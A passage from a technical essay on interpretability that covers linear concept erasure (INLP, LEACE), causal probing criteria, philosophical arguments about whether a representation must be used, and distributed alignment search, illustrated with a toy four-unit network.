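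For a two-valued feature, each round removes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, so the vectors still contained gender information that a linear probe could not decode.

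Belrose and colleagues proved that erasure succeeds, meaning no linear probe can beat a constant guess, if and only if every value of the feature has the same average activation vector. The result holds for all convex losses, including the usual training losses. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on the inputs that share a feature value is at least its loss at their average vector. If these average vectors are all the same, the probe therefore can't do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if they differ, a linear probe can use the difference to beat a constant guess.

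An equivalent condition is that every unit has zero covariance with the feature. A regression from the feature's values to the activations predicts the group averages, so it explains no variance exactly when a linear probe cannot predict the feature from the activations better than a constant guess. The two methods therefore detect a linear relationship in the same cases, but they can give different measures of its strength.

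The condition also shows that one projection is enough for a two-valued feature, because projecting out the difference between the two averages makes them equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that this single projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

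### Erasing with the smallest change

Many transformations make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant) that does so with the smallest mean squared change. Let μ be the average activation vector and M the matrix that whitens the activations, as in the previous section. LEACE then

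1. subtracts μ from h and multiplies the result by M,
2. projects it onto the whitened directions that covary with the feature, using a projection matrix Q,
3. undoes the whitening with the inverse of M (or its pseudoinverse, if some directions have no variance), and
4. subtracts the result from the original h.

In one line,

r(h) = h − M⁺QM(h − μ).

An example is a layer whose two units have the values S + N and N, where S and N are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is the sign of S. Only the first unit's average differs between the two values of the feature, so the mean difference points along that unit's axis. Setting the first unit to zero would equalise the averages, but would also discard the N in that unit. LEACE uses the second unit to identify the N in the first, so it subtracts only S and leaves (N, N). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting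 the first unit to zero.

LEACE therefore shifts activations along the mean difference, but the size of the shift can depend on all the units. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same transformation gives the smallest change whichever inner product we use to measure length. So the choice of coordinates, which was a problem for variance explained, does not matter here as long as we know the means and covariances exactly.

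Some probes can still read a feature from a layer whose average is the same for every value of that feature. Suppose z and s agree on 90 per cent of inputs, and a layer has one unit equal to z − 1.25s. Its average is 0 for both values of z, so it guards z against linear probes. But the unit takes a different value for each of the four combinations of z and s, so a nonlinear probe can read z perfectly. On inputs with s = +1, a linear probe can too, because the unit is −0.25 when z = +1 and −2.25 when z = −1. On all inputs, a threshold at zero would classify z correctly 90 per cent of the time. Training with the usual losses does not find this threshold, because they penalise its few large errors too heavily.

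In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to representations of chest X-rays to erase information about whether a chest tube was present. Tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung in these images. After erasure, probes could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They also warn against testing LEACE on the data used to fit it, because LEACE guarantees that a linear probe trained on those data will fail.

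### Why the number of erased directions is not a dimension

Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". After they removed some directions, others could still predict the label, because words' positions along different directions are correlated. They nevertheless concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. Later researchers have also used the number of INLP rounds to estimate how many dimensions a network devotes to a feature.

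*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) proved that the number of rounds iterative erasure takes depends on the layer's coordinates. Its example is a layer of the form (S + aN, N), where S and N are independent normal variables and the feature is again the sign of S. The layer contains the same information for every value of a, and removing one suitable direction always erases the feature completely. Yet iterative erasure takes one round if a = 0 and two rounds for any other a.

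For example, when a = 1, the best linear probe for S subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). INLP removes this direction and keeps the perpendicular one, (1, 1), where the activations are proportional to S + 2N and still carry information about S. The next round removes (1, 1) too, and with it everything left in the layer, including N. This happens because INLP removes the direction that the probe reads, not the direction (1, 0) along which the feature shifts the average activation.

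With a two-number target, the procedure removed two directions in one set of coordinates and all four in another. Jin and colleagues also ran a practical version with 4,000 samples. It stopped after one round in all 20 runs when a was 0, and ran for at least two rounds in all 20 runs at every tested value of a from 0.5 to 2. At a = 0.25 it stopped after one round because the remaining signal was too weak to pass the stopping rule.

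They found similar effects in features from the video model V-JEPA2, using probes for whether a hand touches an object. After ten removals, fresh probes reached an average AUROC of 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 when the researchers first stretched the coordinates. Rotating the coordinates had no such effect. Jin and colleagues proved that the procedure does not depend on the coordinates if the measure of length changes with them, for example by using the exact covariance of the activations. Their result does not undermine INLP as a method of guarding a feature, but the number of rounds does not measure the size of the representation.

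A feature can also remain readable after the correct number of directions is removed, if those directions were estimated from too little data. In a simulated layer of 1,024 dimensions, Jin and colleagues made a feature depend on a single direction, then removed an estimate of its mean-difference direction. A fresh probe still had an AUROC of 0.881 when the estimate used 100 examples, compared with 0.572 when it used 8,000.

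### Complete erasure and correlated features

In the four-unit network, the mean difference for z points along (1, 3, 0, 0). Removing this direction turns (z, 3z, 0, s) into (0, 0, 0, s). Since z and s are independent, no probe of any kind can then read z, and the first output no longer depends on z. If we set only unit 1 to zero, the first output also stops depending on z, but a probe can still read z perfectly from unit 2. Completeness therefore requires removing copies that the network never uses, which isn't necessary to disable the behaviour.

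If z and s agree on 90 per cent of inputs, removing (1, 3, 0, 0) no longer erases z completely, because unit 4 still predicts it with 90 per cent accuracy. To erase z completely, we would also have to remove unit 4, even though the network uses that unit only for s.

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) address this problem in language models for concepts such as verbal number, which distinguishes "walks" from "walk". Let X be the next word, C its number, h∥ the part of the activation vector in a proposed concept subspace, and h⊥ the part perpendicular to it. They measure information about C using the language model's own next-word probabilities, so they need no separate probe. It would be natural to require that h⊥ have no mutual information with C, or I(C; h⊥) = 0.

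Their example shows what goes wrong. A two-dimensional space has one axis for number and another for the word's stem, "walk" or "go". Suppose the model produces "goes" 70 per cent of the time and "walk" 30 per cent, and never "go" or "walks". The number axis is the correct concept subspace by construction. But after we remove it, the stem still reveals the number, since "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. The remaining information is

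−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits,

which is all the information there was. The correct subspace appears to have erased nothing, and the only way to reach zero is to remove the stem as well.

Guerner and colleagues repair the criterion by treating the two parts as independent. They define a new distribution q, in which

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥).

Stem and number each keep their natural frequencies, but every stem now occurs in both singular and plural. "Goes" has probability 0.49, "go" and "walks" 0.21 each, and "walk" 0.09. The word is singular with probability 0.7 whichever stem it has, so the stem gives no information about number. Under q, the correct subspace passes the test.

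With I_q for mutual information under this distribution and ε for a small tolerance, their four criteria are:

- Erasure: I_q(C; h⊥) < ε. The perpendicular part has almost no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: I_q(C; h) − I_q(C; h∥) < ε. The concept subspace has almost all of it.
- Stability: I_q(X; h | C) − I_q(X; h⊥ | C) < ε. Once we know the concept, the perpendicular part has almost all the other information about the next word.
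- Containment: I_q(X; h∥ | C) < ε. The concept subspace has almost none of that other information.

### Counterfactual states in the repaired criteria

The repair turns an information measure that described natural activations into one that depends on how the model responds to altered ones. In the example, the model never produces an activation vector that combines the stem "go" with the plural. To find the probability of "go" under q, we have to build that vector from parts of two others and calculate which word the model would produce from it. This is an interchange intervention, which replaces h with h − Ph + Ph′, and it is why Guerner and colleagues call q counterfactual.

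The four-unit network shows how the repaired criteria affect the choice of subspace. Let C be the first output, the sign of h1 + h3. On natural inputs, unit 1 fails the original erasure test as a concept subspace because unit 2 still reveals C. Under q, we combine each value of unit 1 with independently drawn values of the other units. The output follows unit 1 alone, so unit 1 passes both erasure and encapsulation. The direction (1, 3, 0, 0) also passes both, since swapping it changes unit 1 along with unit 2. Unit 2 by itself fails, so the repaired criteria no longer count this unused copy as a representation of C, although a probe reads z from it perfectly.

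Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find the one-dimensional subspaces they tested, because optimising their own criteria directly was computationally intractable. They converted the criteria into ratios for which 1 is ideal, such as 1 − I_q(C; h⊥) / I(C; h) for erasure.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Stability | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English verbal number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
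| English verbal number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| French grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

For verbal number, removing one direction erased about three quarters of the information and did little damage to the rest, but the direction alone held only about half of the information. The French result was weaker on both counts. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the shortfalls arose because correlated features had skewed LEACE's results or because the models encode the concepts nonlinearly. They attribute the French result to the model, which was smaller than the English ones and trained on less data.

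They also replaced the activation vector's component in the subspace with one from contexts that called for a chosen number or gender. Both English models then assigned the higher probability to the verb form with the chosen number, almost as reliably as they had originally done for the correct form. In the French model, the replacement did not reliably control gender. The English subspaces were therefore enough to control number, even though they did not contain all the information about it.

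## The argument that a representation must be used

Unit 2 of the four-unit network represents z if a successful probe is enough. It doesn't represent z under the repaired criteria of Guerner and colleagues, because neither output depends on the unit. The right verdict depends on what we want the word "representation" for. Several philosophers and neuroscientists argue that we need the word to explain behaviour, and that activity with no effect on behaviour can't explain it.

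### From explanation to use

Lampinen and colleagues left causality out of their definition for practical reasons. They name Rosa Cao, the philosopher who wrote *Putting representations to use* (2022), as someone who requires it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes Cao as arguing that changing a representation should change later behaviour in ways that make sense given what the representation supposedly stands for. For example, if changing a supposed representation of plural subjects made a language model switch from "walk" to "walks", the effect would make sense, whereas producing gibberish would be an effect unrelated to plurals.

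In *What are representations for?* (2022), a set of workshop slides, Cao distinguishes two places that representations can have in an explanation. They can be what we want to explain, as when neuroscientists ask how a brain manages to represent objects at all. They can also do the explaining, as when we say that an animal fled because it represented a predator. The argument for the causal requirement starts from the explanatory role:

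1. Researchers posit representations in order to explain what a system does.
2. Information that the system never uses explains nothing that it does.
3. So information that the system never uses is not a representation.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise means that a state's content must help to explain behaviour for the state to count as a representation. If explaining behaviour were just one of several reasons to posit representations, unused information might count as a representation for another reason.

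Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, defend this strong reading for brains and set out four criteria. Neural activity must correspond statistically to what it represents and have some causal effect on behaviour. It must have that causal role exclusively, so that blocking the activity blocks the behaviour. It must also serve a purpose, which determines when it counts as mistaken. The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), lists only correlation, causal role and purpose.

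Baker, Lansdell and Kording argue against relying on correspondence alone because it is too easy to find. For example, many animals flee when a dark shape grows quickly in their field of view. The neural activity that makes them flee corresponds reliably to the growing shape, but researchers usually assume that the animal represents something dangerous. The correlation is not enough to determine which of the two the activity represents, so Baker and colleagues look at what the activity does and what it is for.

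Experiments on motion perception in monkeys give an example of evidence that a representation is used. Neurons in the brain's middle temporal area each respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe an experiment in which stimulating neurons tuned to one direction biased the monkeys' reports towards that direction. This effect matches what the neurons supposedly represent, which is what Cao asks for. In other experiments, damage to the area specifically impaired motion perception.

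### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), applies these ideas to language models. The setting is a system that performs a task, which consists of a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The first part of the system turns an input into an activation vector, and the rest turns that vector into an output. The activation vectors for all the task's inputs represent a property if they meet three criteria:

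- **Information:** The activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property for some input in the task.

Harding illustrates the need for such criteria with an invented case. Researchers train the language model BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be true, the model's activations must distinguish nouns from verbs, and its judgements must depend on that distinction. The activation vector for this sentence must also lead the rest of the model to treat "waltzes" as a verb.

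The four-unit network can make the same kind of mistake. If a fault sets unit 1 to −1 on an input where z is +1, the first output is negative, just as it would be if z were −1, so it makes sense to say that unit 1 misrepresents z. A similar fault in unit 2 would make a probe's reading of z wrong but would not change the network's output. On Harding's account, an incorrect representation leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. Misrepresentation in this sense requires use, so unit 2 fails both criteria.

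Yetman thinks the third criterion, which requires only that a representation can be wrong, should be dropped. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, but Yetman replies that a representation alone explains neither. A driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but always lines it up the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is right only about the highways, will do perfectly well by staying on them. These examples show that a driver can fail with an accurate map and succeed with an inaccurate one, but they are a weaker objection to the criterion itself. Harding says that errors usually, though not always, make performance worse, and the second map still misrepresents the side streets even if the driver never needs them.

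Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that different philosophical theories can develop in different ways, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding adds, however, that language researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. Failing the use criterion is therefore a reason to deny that unit 2 represents z, but Harding's framework alone doesn't prove that the denial is correct.

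### What information alone leaves open

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways researchers talk about representations into three levels. At the first level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the information.

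Many things count as representations at the first level. A person's heart rate would represent their excitement, because the two are correlated. Mutual information is symmetric, so a cause would also represent its effects. The content of a representation is often unclear too. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If information is enough, such a neuron represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a small piece of texture all at once.

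An untrained artificial network provides an even simpler example. Lampinen and colleagues report that a linear probe could read their easy feature from its last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The causal requirement would rule this out as a representation, but a comparison with an untrained network would also do so without any intervention.

Errors are a harder problem for the information-only view. Baker, Lange and colleagues give the example of people who put on prism glasses and at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual systems carry as much information about its location as before, so information alone gives no reason to say that they misrepresent where the object is. However, an assumption about purpose is enough to make sense of some errors. When a brain area that responds to faces also responds to an electrical outlet, its activity carries information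 about "a face or an outlet". If we assume that the area's task is to find people, we can call its response to the outlet a mistake without showing that the activity affects behaviour. Actual use matters when we want to know which internal state caused a particular mistake.

### Decodable properties that a task does not need

The second premise of the argument matters in practice only if networks contain information that they don't use. If they used everything that a probe could read, researchers could rely on decoding and skip the interventions. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran an early and influential test of this assumption, the experiment mentioned above in which a property had the same value throughout the training data. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

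For one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs could not use tense to tell the three answers apart. They made two similar datasets, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every direct object was singular. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large random samples of the original data, where these properties varied. They then froze the networks and trained probes to read each property from the sentence vectors, using separate data in which that property varied. Always guessing the same value would have been correct 50 per cent of the time.

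The results below are for a recurrent network that processes each sentence in both directions and averages the resulting vectors.

| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy when it was constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Ravichander and colleagues tested four kinds of network on all three properties. Holding the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points, and in two of the twelve comparisons accuracy rose slightly.

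Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text and already contained grammatical information. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent in the averaging network. Even then, holding tense constant made little difference. With smaller training sets of equal size, accuracy was 63.8 per cent when tense varied and 63.1 per cent when it did not.

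Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task that ruled out other explanations for the result. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters "a" and "b", and the network had to determine whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could detect it from the network's activations far more often than chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this irrelevant information but performed the task equally well.

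These experiments show that a probe can succeed on a property that the task does not require, but they don't quite show that the network doesn't use that property. Training a network only on past-tense sentences doesn't force it to ignore tense, so it might produce a different answer for a present-tense sentence. Ravichander and colleagues did not change the activations to find out, and they recommend interventions for future work. The four-unit network is a cleaner example of the logical point, since we know by construction that no later computation uses unit 2.

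Ravichander and colleagues tested recurrent networks and an even simpler model that adds up word vectors, and left transformers for later work. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how much unused information a current language model contains. The general warning still holds, because a probe works the same way whether or not the rest of the network uses the activity that the probe reads.

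### Purposes other than explaining behaviour

A critic can accept all this and still reject the strong reading of the first premise, because researchers sometimes want to know what a layer represents for reasons unrelated to how the network currently behaves.

Further training is one reason to care about information that a network doesn't use. Adapting a network to a new task depends on whether its activations contain the right information in a convenient form. Baker, Lange and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter whether or how the original network used that information. In the four-unit network, we could add a third output that reads z from unit 2 with a single weight. Someone who knew only which units affected the existing outputs would miss this.

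Actual use can be a helpful guide even when the aim is to find usable information. Brain–computer interfaces, for example, let people control devices with their neural activity. Baker, Lange and colleagues cite research on macaques suggesting that the patterns that work best for this are largely ones that are already well established. They presume this is because the brain already uses them. Activity that correlates with an intended movement but doesn't drive any muscle might therefore be less suitable for controlling a robotic arm than it seems, even though nothing else depends on it.

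Privacy provides a clearer counterexample. Suppose a company shares the activation vectors that its model produces for customers' messages. If a probe can predict a customer's medical condition from these vectors, the customer has lost some privacy, even if the model never uses that information. A definition that required use would then exclude the information, although the company should worry about it.

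Defenders of the requirement can reply without denying that unused information exists or matters. They can say that the shared vectors *carry information* about the customer's condition, and reserve "represents" for information that plays a part in the system's behaviour. They can add that the new output after further training uses unit 2, so unit 2 becomes a representation in the enlarged network. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the argument's conclusion. Researchers who want to explain behaviour still have good reason not to call unused information a representation, but the argument no longer shows that other researchers are wrong to do so.

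Lampinen and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They wanted to know why features with equal roles in a network's output take up such different amounts of its activity. In Cao's terms, they wanted to explain the representations themselves. But they deliberately studied features that the networks had learned to output, not just any information that happened to pass through.

### Used for what, and when

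The second premise refers to information that a system "never uses". Such information is hard to identify because use depends on the task. Baker, Lange and colleagues describe a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat has to find its way through, but relevant if it is looking for a place to climb out. If we define the task more broadly as finding food, wall texture may have been relevant all along.

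Harding accepts this and makes the criteria relative to a task, so the same activations can represent a feature in one task but not in another. In the four-unit network, unit 1 represents z if the task is to produce the first output correctly, but not if only the second output has to be correct.

Yetman objects that this makes representations less useful in explanations. Saying that someone has a map of Toronto explains how they can get from any point in the city to any other. Similarly, saying that a model represents the number of the subject should help explain what it does across many tasks in which number matters. Yetman therefore replaces Harding's task with "robust" behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt.

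Harding's account also allows some of this generality, since we can test the criteria on several tasks and may find that the activations represent the feature in all or most of them. But experiments have to establish that generality, whereas Yetman builds it into the meaning of "represents". Harding's version is easier to test because an experiment always uses particular inputs and outputs, and it makes it harder to claim more than the experiment has shown. Yetman accepts that defining representation relative to a task is not a serious fault, given Harding's practical aims.

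Even within one task, "used" can mean several things. It can mean that the activity affects the output on the current input, but this is usually too strict. A language model might track throughout a clause whether the subject is singular, and need that information only at the verb. Few people would say that the representation first exists at the verb. Similarly, Baker, Lange and colleagues discuss neurons that hold something in working memory that the animal never gets to act on. They suggest that the information can still count as used by the memory system, even if it isn't used in behaviour.

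A looser reading requires only that the activity affect the output on *some* input. Suppose we add a third output to the four-unit network that reports z from unit 2, but only when the input contains a request for it. On this reading, unit 2 represents z even on inputs without a request. This seems reasonable, but it makes it hard to show that a unit's activity is unused. A researcher who changes unit 2 on a thousand inputs and sees no effect may not have tested any that contain the request.

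The weakest reading requires only that the information be usable. Unit 2 passes, because another layer could read z from it with one weight, and so would anything else that a linear probe can read. This reading drops the causal requirement, so what counts as a representation again depends on which family of probes we choose. Baker, Lange and colleagues treat linear decoding as a typical example of their second level because it shows that information is available in a certain format, but not that anything reads it.

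An argument that relies on the second premise therefore has to use one reading of it throughout. It is plausible that information explains nothing about behaviour if it has no effect on what the system does for any input. The premise is much less plausible if it only requires that the information have no effect for the current input, because the information may still explain what the system would have done if that input had continued differently.

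### What the requirement says of the unread copy

With the two original outputs, unit 2 fails every version of the requirement except the one based only on usable information. Statistics on natural inputs are not enough to show this. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a neural response to a feature as the mutual information between the two divided by the feature's entropy, and its specificity as the same mutual information divided by the response's entropy. In the four-unit network, z, unit 1 and unit 2 each have an entropy of one bit, and each of the two units shares one bit of information with z, so both units score 1, the maximum, on both measures.

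Pohl and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a brain area represents the ripeness of an apple and helps a person decide whether to eat it. Some of its activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. Activity in the neighbouring area carries information about the apple and predicts what the person will do, but Pohl and colleagues say that this area is not functional as a representation of ripeness, because it doesn't cause the decision.

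The system's mistakes don't always reveal which unit an output uses. If noise sometimes flips unit 1 but leaves unit 2 alone, only unit 1 predicts the errors in the first output. But if unit 2 copies unit 1 *after* the noise has affected it, unit 2 will also predict every error, although no output reads it. Pohl and colleagues conclude that observation can never completely rule out such hidden common causes, so they particularly value experiments that change the activity directly.

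Whether each copy counts as a representation is less clear when a network uses both. Suppose the first output were the sign of h1 + h2. If we set either unit to zero, the other still produces the right answer. According to Baker, Lansdell and Kording, if either of two parallel groups of neurons can drive a behaviour, we can't say that one of them is *the* representation. Either both belong to a larger representation, or neither has a distinctive enough role. Their view makes sense for the pair of units, which together carry z to the output. But we shouldn't infer that each unit is unused because the network can do without it. Harding's claim that a system would have failed the task if it had not represented the property is also true of the pair but not of either unit.

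An effect on behaviour isn't enough either, even when the activity carries information about the feature, because the feature may be correlated with another. If z and s agree on 90 per cent of inputs, unit 4 carries information about z and controls the second output, but the network uses it only for s. Pohl and colleagues would notice that unit 4 provides no further information about z once we know s. Cao's condition also excludes unit 4 as a representation of z, as long as we take the behaviour related to z to be the first output, which does not change when unit 4 does.

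These verdicts all depend on which part of the network we test. Harding's criteria apply to the activations as a whole, and the whole layer (z, 3z, 0, s) carries information about z that the network uses. The mean-difference direction (1, 3, 0, 0) also passes, because any change along it changes unit 1, which the network reads. But most of the variation in that direction comes from unit 2, the unread copy. Requiring only that *something* in a subspace be used therefore does not exclude the unread copy.

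### Requiring both prediction and effect

Several recent definitions require both a statistical relationship and a causal effect without adopting a full theory of representation. *Representation biases*, for example, treats activity as a representation to the extent that it meets both conditions. Harding calls starting from what researchers can test a kind of "representational pragmatism" and credits the idea to Cao. For a pragmatist, it is enough that a probe picks out the relevant activity and that intervening on that activity has the expected effect, without asking what representations really are.

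The words "to the extent that" make this a matter of degree, which suits cases where decoding is imperfect or an intervention works only some of the time. But the definition doesn't include a way to weigh decoding against effect. Unit 2 has perfect decoding and no effect, while a noisy unit might have mediocre decoding and a moderate effect. We can't use the definition to decide which is more of a representation unless we require a representation to have some effect.

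Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The system must exploit the information in a way that fits its content. If someone soaks up spilled milk with a street map, the map has an effect, but not because of the information it carries about streets. This requirement addresses a worry that Yetman takes from the philosopher William Ramsey, that the term "representation" becomes empty if it applies to every causal step between input and output.

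Yetman claims only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, and is neutral on whether they are necessary. Unit 1 meets them, at least if we take the first output to be robust. Unit 2 doesn't, but it might still represent z. Like Harding's building blocks, these conditions are better at showing that something is a representation than that it isn't. Concluding that unused information is never a representation requires a stronger claim, such as that of Baker, Lansdell and Kording.

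Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that must both predict a concept's "presence or expression" and be causally relevant to it. Presence and expression can differ. For example, whether a request is harmful is a property of the input, while refusing it is something the model does. A direction could predict harmful requests without affecting refusals, or affect refusals without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To apply the definition, we have to say whether the concept we mean is harmfulness or refusal.

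Passing both the predictive and causal tests shows that a subspace carries information about a concept and has an effect, but not that it is the only or complete representation of the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models that affects how likely they are to refuse requests, but it may be only one of several structures involved, and some of the others may not be directions.

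### How far the dispute is about words

Some of the disagreement is only about the meaning of the word "representation". Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, remarks that neuroscientists use the term without controversy while philosophers of mind argue about it a great deal. Kording, quoted in Penn Today's *defining neural representation*, says it "might mean something very different from one professor to another". Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, whatever it does. Someone who uses the word this way can say that unit 2 is part of a representation without contradicting Harding.

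We can test whether a dispute is verbal by describing the facts without the disputed word. Unit 2 varies with z, a linear probe can read z from it, and neither output depends on it. Both sides accept all of this, and no further experiment on the four-unit network would settle whether unit 2 "really" represents z. Baker, Lange and colleagues similarly do not rank their three levels, and say that each suits different research.

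The disagreement matters when someone establishes that a model represents a feature in one sense and draws conclusions that require another. For example, Harding notes that researchers who try to remove gender bias from a language model's internal states implicitly assume that the model represents something like the gender of doctors. A probe can show that gender is readable from the activations, but it may have found a copy of this information that the model doesn't use. Removing only that copy wouldn't stop the model from acting on gender. A researcher who wants to stop other people from reading gender from the activations would still need to remove it, along with any copies the model does use.

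## Defining the subspace by interventions

To test whether a network uses a subspace in a way that fits its supposed content, we must decide what change to make and what effect to expect. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, offers a way to decide both.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

We begin with an algorithm that has named variables. For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might add the units digits, record in a variable called "carry" whether there is a 1 to carry, and then add the tens digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but give the carry its value from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer becomes 32.

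*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how a language model could contain the same variable. We run the model on both sums and copy part of its activations from the second run into the first. If the model answers 32, and similar swaps match the algorithm for other pairs of sums, that part of the activations plays the role of the carry.

The swap is an interchange intervention, carried out in the model and in the algorithm. The input that we run (17 + 25) is the base, and the input that provides the new value (30 + 47) is the source. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects. Let τ be a function that translates states of the network N into values of the variables in the algorithm A. Then for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate, we need

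τ(N(x; i)) = A(τ(x); τ(i)).

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

Whether this holds depends on which part of the network we match to each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees,

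h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2, h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2,

and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks that both are 1.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable in the algorithm changes its output to "true". Swapping the first unit in the network raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 1.54, so the output is still "false". Swapping the projection onto the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead changes the activations to (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the output is "true". Neither unit matches the first variable, but this direction matches it for every pair of inputs.

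### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can try every direction in a layer with thousands of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by gradient descent. For a layer of n units, it works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, and the number of dimensions k that the subspace should have.
2. Choose a base input and a source input. Work out what the algorithm outputs on the base when the variable takes its value from the source.
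3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors h and h_source.
4. Replace h with h + RᵀR(h_source − h) and let the rest of the network run. The matrix R has k rows of n numbers. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
5. Adjust R so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with many pairs of inputs.

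Because of the conditions on R, RᵀR is the projection P onto the subspace spanned by its rows. Step 4 is therefore the swap h − Ph + Ph_source from earlier sections, with a subspace that training can change. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

If the algorithm has several variables, DAS gives each one its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The researcher has to fix the number of dimensions of each subspace in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, swaps the coordinate in proportion to its weight, and learns where each variable's subspace should end.

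Unlike a probe, which learns to predict the feature's value from the activations, DAS learns to change the network's output. It can therefore leave out a copy of the feature that has no effect on the output, even if a probe could predict the feature perfectly from that copy.

### Which directions pass in the four-unit network

The four-unit network has activations h = (z, 3z, 0, s), and its outputs are the signs of h1 + h3 and of h4. Suppose the algorithm stores z in a variable Z and returns the sign of Z as its first output and the sign of s as its second. The four possible inputs form 16 ordered pairs of a base and a source. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each output matches the algorithm's after a swap, and the percentage for which both do.

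| Part swapped | First output matches (%) | Second output matches (%) | Both match: IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direction (1, 3, 0, 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unit 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Unit 3 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Unit 4 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Whole layer | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Unit 2, the unread copy of z, scores 50 per cent only because half of the pairs have the same z in the base and the source, and for those pairs the output shouldn't change. Swapping unit 2 fails whenever z differs. A unit can therefore have an IIA well above zero without affecting the output, so we have to compare its IIA with the score for making no swap. The second output matters because swapping the whole layer, as in the last row, always controls the first output but also carries over s.

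The test excludes unit 2 by itself, but it doesn't select a unique subspace. Consider a direction in the plane of units 1 and 2, at an angle θ from the axis of unit 1. Swapping along this direction changes the first unit from z to

z + cos θ (cos θ + 3 sin θ)(z′ − z),

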